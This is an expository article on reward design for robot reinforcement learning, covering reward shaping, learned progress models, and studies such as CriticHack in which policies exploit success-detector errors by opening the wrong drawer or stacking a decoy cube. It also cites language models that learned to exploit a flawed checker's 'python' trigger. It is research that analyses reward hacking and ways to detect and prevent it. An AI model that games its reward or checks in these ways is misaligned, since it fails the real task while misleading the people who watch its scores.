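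The time limit also affects how often an untrained robot succeeds. A longer limit gives it more time to reach the goal by chance, but it may spend that time stuck in a corner. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how often random movements reached the goal in simulation under different limits. Settings with more hits led to better learning. They then chose time limits for four real robots so that the starting policy would reach the goal more than ten times in 20,000 steps, which takes about half an hour to check at ten actions a second. All four robots learned from camera images within two to three hours, without demonstrations or a dense reward. However, the tasks only required reaching a target, and random movement does that far more often than it completes a task like inserting a plug.

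### Paid to hover

The obvious way to use a progress estimate is to pay it out at every step. Suppose a gripper holds a plug just above its socket, at a progress of 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it stays there for ever, it earns

$$0.9 + 0.99\times 0.9 + 0.99^2\times 0.9 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1-0.99} = 90.$$

If the robot inserts the plug at the next step, it receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. Hovering therefore yields 90 times as much reward as finishing. Limiting the attempt to 200 steps still leaves a reward of 78 for hovering.

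If the attempt continued after success, the finished state would receive a reward of 1 per step, or 100 in total. Finishing would then earn slightly more reward than hovering. But if the model scores the inserted plug at 0.88 because the gripper hides it, hovering earns more reward again.

Rewarding gains in progress without penalising losses creates a different problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides). In a similar example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball collects more reward from touches than from goals.

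### Paying for the change in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a robot, the potential could be the predicted progress. At every step, the learning algorithm receives the ordinary reward plus a shaping term,

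$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the shaping terms is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}(\gamma\Phi_T-\Phi_{T-1})=\gamma^T\Phi_T-\Phi_0,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is short for $\Phi(s_t)$. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the program sets the potential to 0 when the attempt ends, only $-\Phi_0$ remains. That amount depends on where the attempt started and not on what the robot did. All policies lose the same amount, so their order does not change.

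The same holds for individual decisions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action, the best action does not change.

The table applies this to the hovering gripper. It shows the discounted return, starting from a progress of 0.9, under three rewards: 1 only on success, the progress score at every step, and 1 on success plus shaping.

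| What the robot does | Success only | Progress at every step | Success plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts the plug at the next step | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hovers at 0.9 for ever | 0 | 90 | −0.9 |
| Slips back to 0.3 and stays there | 0 | 30 | −0.9 |

The last column is always the first minus 0.9, so shaping removes the incentive to hover. It also provides information earlier. A move from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an immediate reward of 0.094, and a slip from 0.9 to 0.3 gives one of −0.603. With the success reward alone, the learning algorithm would need many complete attempts to learn that the slip was a mistake.

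Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial guess at the values. A good guess shortens training, which can still correct a bad one. The ideal potential is therefore the value function of the best policy.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successful robot learning has used simpler step rewards without this guarantee. The sensor-based rewards for opening doors and turning valves are examples.

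### What the guarantee requires

The shaping term has to use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. VIP's reward, for example, is the plain difference between two distances, without a discount factor. If a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 gains 0.5 in progress and loses it again at the next step, the discounted total is 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005. Repeating this forever adds up to about 0.25, which is small compared with 90 but still more than zero.

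The potential also has to be 0 at the end of every attempt, including failures and time-outs. Suppose the program keeps the final progress score instead. One policy always holds the plug at a progress score of 0.9 until time runs out. Another tries to insert it, succeeding 40% of the time and otherwise dropping it, which returns progress to 0. Ignoring discounting, each success earns 2 (1 for the success and 1 for the final progress), so the second policy averages 0.8. The first earns 0.9, so training would favour it even though it never inserts the plug.

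*AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long tasks made up of short ones, does not meet this condition. It adds no shaping on the last step of an attempt, so it never subtracts the credit for the progress reached just before. It also reduces the weight of the shaping term during training, which should limit the effect.

A learned potential will contain errors. Suppose each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the task takes 100 steps. The real change per step is about 0.01, while the error in the difference between two scores is about 0.07, so a single shaping reward is mostly noise. The errors cancel over the whole attempt if the program uses the same score for a state when the robot arrives and when it leaves. *AtomicRL* ensures this by storing each potential for the next step. Random errors therefore slow learning without changing its goal.

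Consistent errors in a reward model's scores can push early training in the wrong direction. In a simulated door-closing task, the scores from the model in *Rewarding DINO* fell while an expert policy was moving into position and peaked only once the door was closed. Using such scores as the potential in reward shaping would penalise the robot for moving into position, which it must do to close the door. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy remains the best, but not that a robot will find it in the time available.

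*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained on the success reward alone with policies that also received shaping from one of three progress models. The policies learned corrections to a frozen base policy on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a set of manipulation benchmarks. The table gives success rates after a fixed number of steps, averaged over ten tasks and five runs.

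| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Robometer raised success by 13 to 14 points on two of the sets but lowered it by 10 points on Goal. The variation between runs is too small to easily explain that drop. Shaping with a general-purpose progress model can therefore raise or lower success, even when the model has been fine-tuned on 200 recordings from the same set of tasks, as Robometer had been here.

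Event2Reward's own model helped on all four sets. Like other progress models, it learns from elapsed time in successful recordings, but it also learns from comparisons within a single attempt. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model must score the frames with the cup on the table lower than those before the drop and after the recovery. These comparisons suit shaping, which depends on changes from one moment to the next.

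In a separate test on four tasks, adding the comparisons raised the success rate, averaged over all of training, from 19.6% to 36.7%. With comparisons between whole attempts, the kind Robometer uses, the rate was 19.4%. Yet the model trained on whole attempts picked the successful attempt in about 95% of pairs, so a model can rank finished attempts well and still give poor guidance on individual steps.

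That test also gives a sense of how much luck affects the results. One version of the model produced scores that varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, so its shaping was close to zero and its reward was almost the same as the success reward alone. Its policies still ended nine points lower over five runs, at 17.9% success against 27.1%. The full method reached 74.7%, a much larger difference from the success reward.

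### A cost for every step

A simpler remedy, which Liang and colleagues used with Robometer on a real arm, is to set the reward at every step before success to the predicted progress minus 1. If the predicted progress stays at 0.9 forever, the total discounted reward is then −10 instead of 90. The program also doesn't have to store earlier scores.

This reward is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. Standing still never raises the total reward, but taking a longer route that looks more advanced can. Suppose one way of inserting a plug takes 20 steps at a progress of about 0.1, and another takes 100 steps at about 0.9. Without discounting, the penalties add up to about 18 for the fast route and 10 for the slow one, so the slow route scores better.

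Step costs also give a policy an incentive to end an attempt early. A robot with a progress score of 0.1 and 100 steps left will lose about 57 if it makes no headway. It loses almost nothing if it presses too hard and triggers a safety stop that ends the attempt, so a policy that is making little progress may learn to press too hard.

Vasan and colleagues dealt with this problem for time-outs. Their robot received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached the goal. When time ran out, the robot moved to a new starting position but kept the same goal, and its return kept accumulating, with an added penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −385. Treating safety stops the same way would remove the robot's incentive to cause them.

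They compared this constant −1 reward with two others on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. One penalised distance from the target at every step and gave 1 per step inside it. The other gave 1 per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere. They did 30 training runs with each reward on each version of the task. Learning was fastest with the distance reward, and slowest and most uneven with the constant −1. But the final policies trained with −1 reached the large target about three times as fast and the small one twice as fast, and stayed inside longer. On the small target, they also scored higher on the distance reward than the policies trained to maximise it.

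A step reward can therefore speed up learning and still lead to a worse policy. The comparison covers only simple reaching, and the constant reward differed from the others in both its values and its rules for ending an attempt.

### Learned rewards against success alone

Lee and colleagues compared reward types before building RoboReward. They took three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and used the simulator to label videos of attempts in three ways: success or failure, progress as a continuous number, and progress in five levels. They trained a vision-language model on each kind of label, then used each model's output as the reward for improving a policy already trained on demonstrations.

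Policies trained with either kind of learned progress score improved almost as quickly as those trained with the simulator's own success signal. Policies trained with the learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse. Each result is an average of three runs.

All of these rewards came once, at the end of the attempt, so the experiment does not compare sparse rewards with dense ones. It shows that the form of the label matters when a model has to predict it. The true success signal worked well, so a lack of partial credit can't be the main reason the learned version did badly. The size of the model's mistakes is a more likely cause. If a plug is almost in its socket, a binary judge that gets it wrong gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, while a five-level judge that is off by one level gives 5 instead of 4, an error of only a quarter of the range.

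Liang and colleagues compared rewards at every step with a success reward alone by training policies from scratch in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave. Policies given rewards at every step by a version of Robometer trained on other LIBERO tasks needed a quarter to a half as much practice as those given only the success reward. They had picked tasks on which policies trained with the success reward alone eventually succeed nearly 100% of the time, so the gain was in speed.

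In Robometer's test on a real arm, policies learned from fixed recordings instead of practice. The dataset for putting bread in an oven contained 30 successes and 45 failures, recorded with an SO-101 arm. The dataset for putting a bowl on a plate contained 20 successes and 15 failures, along with recordings of two other tasks in the same scene. On average, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of two alternatives, a success reward and RoboReward's scores.

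The discount factor helps explain the difference. Liang and colleagues tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 with every reward, and Robometer did best at 0.9. A reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its value at 0.99 but only 1.5% at 0.9, so a single reward at the end has little influence on early steps at 0.9. Rewards at every step remain useful there, and the value function has to predict less of the future, so its estimates are steadier. The experiment covered only two tasks and included no practice on the robot, so it could not show whether a policy would learn to exploit Robometer's errors.

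Nie and colleagues let real Franka arms practise for 30 minutes, including resets. For each task and reward, they trained three policies and tested each one in 20 attempts.

| Tasks | Success only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertions | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three tasks with a pretrained π0 policy | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Both progress models helped on average. Results with the success reward came closer to theirs when the robot started from π0, as the expected wait for a first success would suggest, although the tasks and learning methods also differed. On plug insertion, an additional run with Event2Reward reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes, while one with the success reward took about 45. The policy trained with the success reward was still learning when the 30-minute test ended.

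### When a binary reward is enough

HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials with a binary reward, and training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks. That is compatible with the figures of 23.3% and 66.7%, because HIL-SERL had more time, a person who steered the arm towards success, and a classifier trained on the exact scene. With the person and the classifier, the binary reward arrived often and was usually right.

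Lee and colleagues' tests on a real arm also fit this explanation. A person's binary verdicts led to better policies than RoboReward's five-level scores, whereas in simulation, learned graded rewards did better than learned binary ones. A rough grade is more useful than an unreliable yes or no, but less useful than an accurate one.

A laboratory can run the base policy before training to see how often it already succeeds. If it succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, a reliable success detector is probably enough, perhaps with a small penalty per step. If all 50 attempts fail, the success rate could still be anywhere from zero to 6%. Demonstrations are then the safer addition, because they do not depend on a model's estimates of progress. Adding shaping to the success reward can further shorten the wait for successes if the progress model recognises setbacks well on that task.

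A single reward at the end is least likely to be enough for long tasks. If a robot completes each stage half the time, it will finish a two-stage task in one attempt out of four, but a ten-stage task in only one out of 1,024.

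## How policies exploit a detector's false positives

Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and its success detector is wrong 5% of the time on both successes and failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the detector correctly labels 47.5 of them as successes on average. The other 950 fail, but the detector also labels an average of 47.5 of those as successes. Half of the rewards are therefore false, even though the detector is 95% accurate.

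Checking every frame also gives the detector more chances to report a false success. If it wrongly passes 0.1% of the frames in a failed attempt and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 200 frames is $1-0.999^{200}$, or 18%. At a success rate of 5%, failed attempts would then produce more than three times as many rewards as successful ones.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

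A policy can still learn from rewards that are half false, provided the errors are random. In the first example, a successful attempt earns 0.95 on average and a failed one earns 0.05, so success still pays 19 times as much. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general condition for language models whose answers an unreliable checker grades. Learning goes in the right direction when

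$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

is above zero. Here $J$ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards for programming tasks at random, accuracy rose with a positive $J$ and fell with a negative one. The share of false rewards also shrinks as the policy improves. At a success rate of 50%, the same detector gives only one false reward in 20.

In this theory, random errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. In practice, training time is limited, so slower learning can also mean a worseies policy. Lin, Baweja and Held tested the effect of random errors on a simulated arm in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) by randomly relabeling some failures as successes or some successes as failures. The arm learned to reach its target even with a very high false-negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply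 as the false-positive rate rose. A likely reason is that an untrained arm spends most of its time away from the target, so even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false rewards than true ones.

Errors that a policy can repeat are more dangerous. Suppose a drawer detector still passes 5% of failures, but only those where the arm opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one, and it passes these every time. At the start of training, the number of false rewards is the same as before. But a policy that always opens the upper drawer would earn 1 per attempt, while one that always opens the middle drawer would earn 0.95. As training leads the policy to open the upper drawer more often, the false-positive rate climbs from 5% towards 100%, and $J$ falls from 0.90 towards −0.05.

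A policy can come to exploit false positives even if the learning algorithm has no information about the detector. Attempts vary by chance, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If the reward came from a random error, repeating the behaviour will usually earn nothing, and the algorithm will gradually stop favouring it, but a behaviour that itself triggers the error earns another reward with every repetition.

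In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same distinction across 58 studies of language models. In one experiment, a checker of arithmetic answers also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Training with this checker reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it.

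Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy to assemble a nut in simulation, with a vision-language model's judgments as the only reward. The policy's reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewarded agents in the video game Montezuma's Revenge when the embedding of their behaviour was similar to the instruction's. The agents settled on easy actions, such as moving in the right direction, and neglected harder ones that required good timing.

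### When false negatives also do harm

A false negative mostly delays learning. If a robot succeeds once in 100 attempts and the detector misses half of its successes, the robot needs 200 attempts on average to get its first reward, instead of 100. Lin and colleagues accepted false negatives in order to design a reward with no false positives. The reward is positive only when the camera image exactly matches the goal image, which practically never happens. The program therefore goes back over recorded movements and treats an image the robot reached as the goal. Policies trained this way did about as well as policies rewarded from the true state.

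Even so, Lin and colleagues filtered out likely false negatives to speed up learning. If a step had no reward but the value function rated it as highly as a finished task, they discarded it.

Systematic false negatives can slow learning, change what the policy learns, or prevent it from learning at all. If the forearm hides the drawer whenever the robot pulls from the left, the policy may learn to pull from the right, which does little harm if both ways work. But if the detector rejects every kind of success that the policy can currently produce, the policy gets no success signal to learn from. This is a particular risk on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. On a robot, a missed success also lets the attempt continue, and the arm may push the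 drawer shut again.

These drawbacks limit how strict a detector should be. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label robot attempts. The model's plain yes-or-no answers marked too many attempts as successes, so *VLAW* counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. However, a higher threshold helps only when false successes score lower than real ones.

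### Full marks for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues trained a real arm to take a bowl from a dish rack. In one run, an attempt counted as a success if RoboReward gave it 5 out of 5, the highest possible score. RoboReward produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, so almost nine in ten of the successes it reported were false. In a separate run, Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives.

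Many of RoboReward's false positives were for moving an object other than the bowl, which is why the policy trained with it improved less than the one trained with Robometer. The two models' false positives were counted on different attempts, and a policy that has learned to move the wrong object gives its detector more chances to mistake that for success.

In the two-stage task, RoboReward often passed attempts in which the corn landed near the pot. This also affected the policy, which after training often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

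### CriticHack: success and wrong-object failures rise together

A flat success rate is a sign that something is wrong with the reward, but Luo and colleagues found in *CriticHack* that a policy can also learn to exploit a reward model while its success rate rises. They trained policies in simulation against frozen reward models, then determined what each policy had done from the simulator's state, which the reward models never received.

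The first task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it instead pulled the upper drawer further open, which counted as a wrong-object failure. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, on 512 test episodes per policy.

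| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards increased wrong-object failures at least as much as they increased success. The completion signal raised success more than the learned rewards did and barely changed wrong-object failures, so the task and the learning algorithm cannot explain the increase in those failures. The wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 points higher after training with Robometer's success probability than with the completion signal, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. The difference was 8.3 points when Luo and colleagues added three more runs for each reward.

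The success test in Robometer's published recipe passed 89% of wrong-object failures but 73% of successes on a separate set of drawer attempts. It also passed these failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. The recipe penalizes every step until the test ends the attempt, so a policy could earn a higher return by opening the wrong drawer than by doing the task.

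Luo and colleagues also tested a second starting policy, comparing the same test episodes before and after training with Robometer, over five runs. The extra wrong-object failures came mainly from attempts that had originally opened neither drawer far enough. Of these attempts, 189 became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Far fewer attempts switched between the two drawers, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 changing the other way.

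The policies behaved similarly on a physical Franka arm, without any further training. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with Robometer than with the completion signal. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. Someone who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise from 10.8% to 17.5% and might have kept training.

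### Why an AUROC of 0.85 hid the problem

Before training, Robometer appeared to distinguish successes from failures well on this task. Its AUROC on the starting policy's 512 attempts was 0.850, meaning it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. In the other 352, the policy opened neither drawer far enough, which was easy to recognise.

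The overall AUROC is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are:

$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914.$$

Robometer could tell successes from easy failures (AUROC 0.914) but barely beat guessing on wrong-object failures (0.539). Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. With the second starting policy, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes. Across attempts from before and during training, the AUROC between the two was 0.372, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

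Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction but kept the same videos. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to almost zero, so it did use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer but not which drawer to open. RoboReward 8B had the same error.

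*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a reward model's low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, the gap between the true return of the trained policy and that of the best policy. The error is an average over recorded attempts, but training changes which attempts occur. Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, and 1% of the recordings show the arm opening the upper drawer instead. If a reward model gives each of those recordings 1 instead of 0 and scores the rest correctly, its average error is only 0.01. Yet a policy that always opens the upper drawer would earn the same perfect reward as one that always opens the middle drawer, while never succeeding at the task.

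### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain their result with a simplified model of training. The policy gains reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let $q_i$ be the share of attempts that had outcome $i$ at the start, $p_i$ the share after training, and $r_i$ the average reward for that outcome. Treating every attempt with the same outcome as earning the same reward, training maximises

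$$\sum_i p_i r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares have moved. The temperature $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a lower temperature means stronger optimisation.

The shares must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't increase the total, so $r_i-\beta\log(p_i/q_i)$ must be the same for every outcome. Solving for $p_i$ gives

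$$p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

When the temperature is high, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the formula becomes

$$p_i\approx q_i\left(1+\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all starting attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its reward is above that average, even if another outcome earns more.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. At a temperature of $\beta = 0.5$, the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ are 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. Multiplying these by the starting shares and rescaling the products to total 100% gives the second row below.

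| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase at the expense of the other failures. The trained policies ended at about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures, close to the second row, although the temperature of 0.5 is only an illustration. Luo and colleagues made a more careful prediction by reweighting all 512 attempts individually and choosing the temperature that matched the measured gain in reward. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2.

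If every attempt of a given kind earned the same reward, successes would eventually dominate at very low temperatures because 0.64 is more than 0.61. But real scores vary within each kind, and strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring attempts. If those are wrong-object failures, success can fall. Luo and colleagues observed this in a separate experiment in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training with the simulator's signal instead produced 54 successes.

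The model can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already produces, whereas real training also creates new behaviour. Its predictions of how much success will change can be far off. For a different reward on the second starting policy, it predicted a 33-point gain, about twice the measured 16 points.

### Two cubes and one choice

The average in this rule should cover only the attempts that an outcome can replace. On the drawer task, training can turn almost any kind of attempt into a wrong-object failure, so those failures should be compared with all attempts. Luo and colleagues' second task is to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block next to a decoy cube, and the starting policy tends to choose a cube by its position, whatever its colour. If training strengthens the preference for one position, stacks from that position replace stacks from the other, so decoy stacks should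 be compared only with correct stacks.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second of two positions. With a nearly red decoy cube in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make decoy stacks more common, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks scored 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. As predicted, training then eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88%.

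In a third version, the decoy was again in the second position, but it was blue in some episodes and nearly red in others. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube a score of only 0.17. The policy chose a position largely regardless of the decoy's colour, so the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for nearly red. The policy stopped stacking the decoy in either colour, even though it had exploited the error when the decoy was always nearly red. Whether a policy exploits a given error can therefore depend on the variety of objects in training.

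### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a laboratory can apply it before spending time on training. Luo and colleagues' check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

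The table shows the results of applying the check to the learned rewards in the main experiments. The comparison score is the average over all attempts on the drawer task and over correct stacks on the stacking task.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Wrong-object rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
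| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, nearly red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, nearly red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoy colours | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

The check was right in all seven cases, although Luo and colleagues applied it to two of them only after training. Those two used Robometer's success probability on the drawer task, one with each starting policy. The check also gave the right warning on videos of the real arm, where Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

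The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, so a person could label the attempts on a real robot. But small samples may contain few of the failures that matter. At the real arm's starting rate of 8.3%, 120 attempts include only ten wrong-object failures.

The check can also only find categories of failure that someone thought of in advance. A check for wrong drawers would not detect a policy that hides the drawer with its forearm, unless the labels included that as a separate outcome. If the starting policy never hides the drawer, there is no score for that failure to compare. To find such failures, the laboratory has to label attempts during training, and it can then use those attempts to update the detector. The evidence for the check also comes from only one research group and two tasks.

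Limiting how far training moves the policy does not fix a reward that fails the check. Wrong-object failures were already increasing at the first checkpoint and kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Putting the other drawer back

To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues removed the visual evidence that led Robometer to give wrong-object failures high scores. After each simulated attempt, the program re-renders the eight frames that Robometer will receive. For each frame, it restores the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named objects as they were. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, Robometer receives a video in which no drawer opens.

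On the drawer task, this reduced the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The check now predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's completion signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded 18.3% of the time and had wrong-object failures 10.8% of the time. In the stacking arrangement that had led to exploitation, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

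Rendering the frames again without moving any objects did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes on the drawer task. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes to 25 out of 512.

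The repair requires a simulator that can restore its state and a list of the objects named in the instruction. A robot training on hardware has no equivalent way to edit its camera images. The repair also doesn't correct errors involving the right object, such as corn that lands beside the pot. Because the repair erases changes to other objects, the reward can't discourage side effects. A policy that opens both drawers gets the same score as one that opens only the middle drawer. For some tasks, the edited video might make no sense. If a robot has to move a mug before opening a cupboard, putting the mug back would place it in the path of the open door.

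Training a small classifier on labelled outcomes avoids the need for edited images. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer attempts, including attempts by policies that had already practised with learned rewards. Starting from the second policy, they used the product of the classifier's output and Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 15.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier's output alone worked just as well, so including Robometer gave no measurable benefit. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could label 384 videos in about an hour at ten seconds each.

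## Retraining the detector while the policy learns

The drawer classifier that stopped the wrong-object failures was trained partly on attempts by policies that had already practised with a learned reward. Most success classifiers are trained only on images from before practice and then stay fixed, even though practice produces behaviour that those images don't show. The alternative is to keep retraining the classifier on the policy's attempts as it practises.

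### Outside the training images

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives an example of a fixed classifier failing. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward was the classifier's probability of success. The policy learned an odd arm movement that raised this probability to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The classifier's training set had no examples of this kind of failure.

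Training constrains a classifier's output only on images similar to those it was trained on. On other images, the output may be high or low largely by chance. An hour of practice at ten steps a second produces 36,000 images, and the learning algorithm steers the policy towards those that score highest.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) observed the same problem in simulation. An arm that was supposed to lift a banana-shaped object dropped it and still earned a high reward, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Xu and Denil also trained several reward models and used the lowest of their predictions. On a walking task this helped at first, but performance soon fell because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached.

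### The retraining loop

The basic remedy has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and store its images and actions.
2. Add the new images to the classifier's training set as failures.
3. Retrain the classifier to separate them from the success images.
4. Recompute the rewards of the stored steps with the new classifier.
5. Train the policy on those rewards and return to step 1.

If the policy finds an arm pose that fools the classifier, images of that pose soon accumulate among the failure examples, and retraining lowers their score. No one has to anticipate the pose or label it.

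Step 4 matters because many algorithms for real robots train repeatedly on old data. Suppose the store contains 500 images of the arm hiding the marker, each with a reward of 0.98. The new classifier might give them 0.02, but the old rewards, if left in place, would keep raising the value of hiding the marker. The program can compute each reward when it draws the step for training, instead of rewriting the whole store. Xu and Denil's algorithm draws a batch of stored steps, updates the classifier on it, and then computes the batch's rewards.

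### VICE: making success likely

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, derived a version of this loop called VICE. They treat success as an event $e_t$ that may happen at any step, and define the reward as the logarithm of its probability:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t).$$

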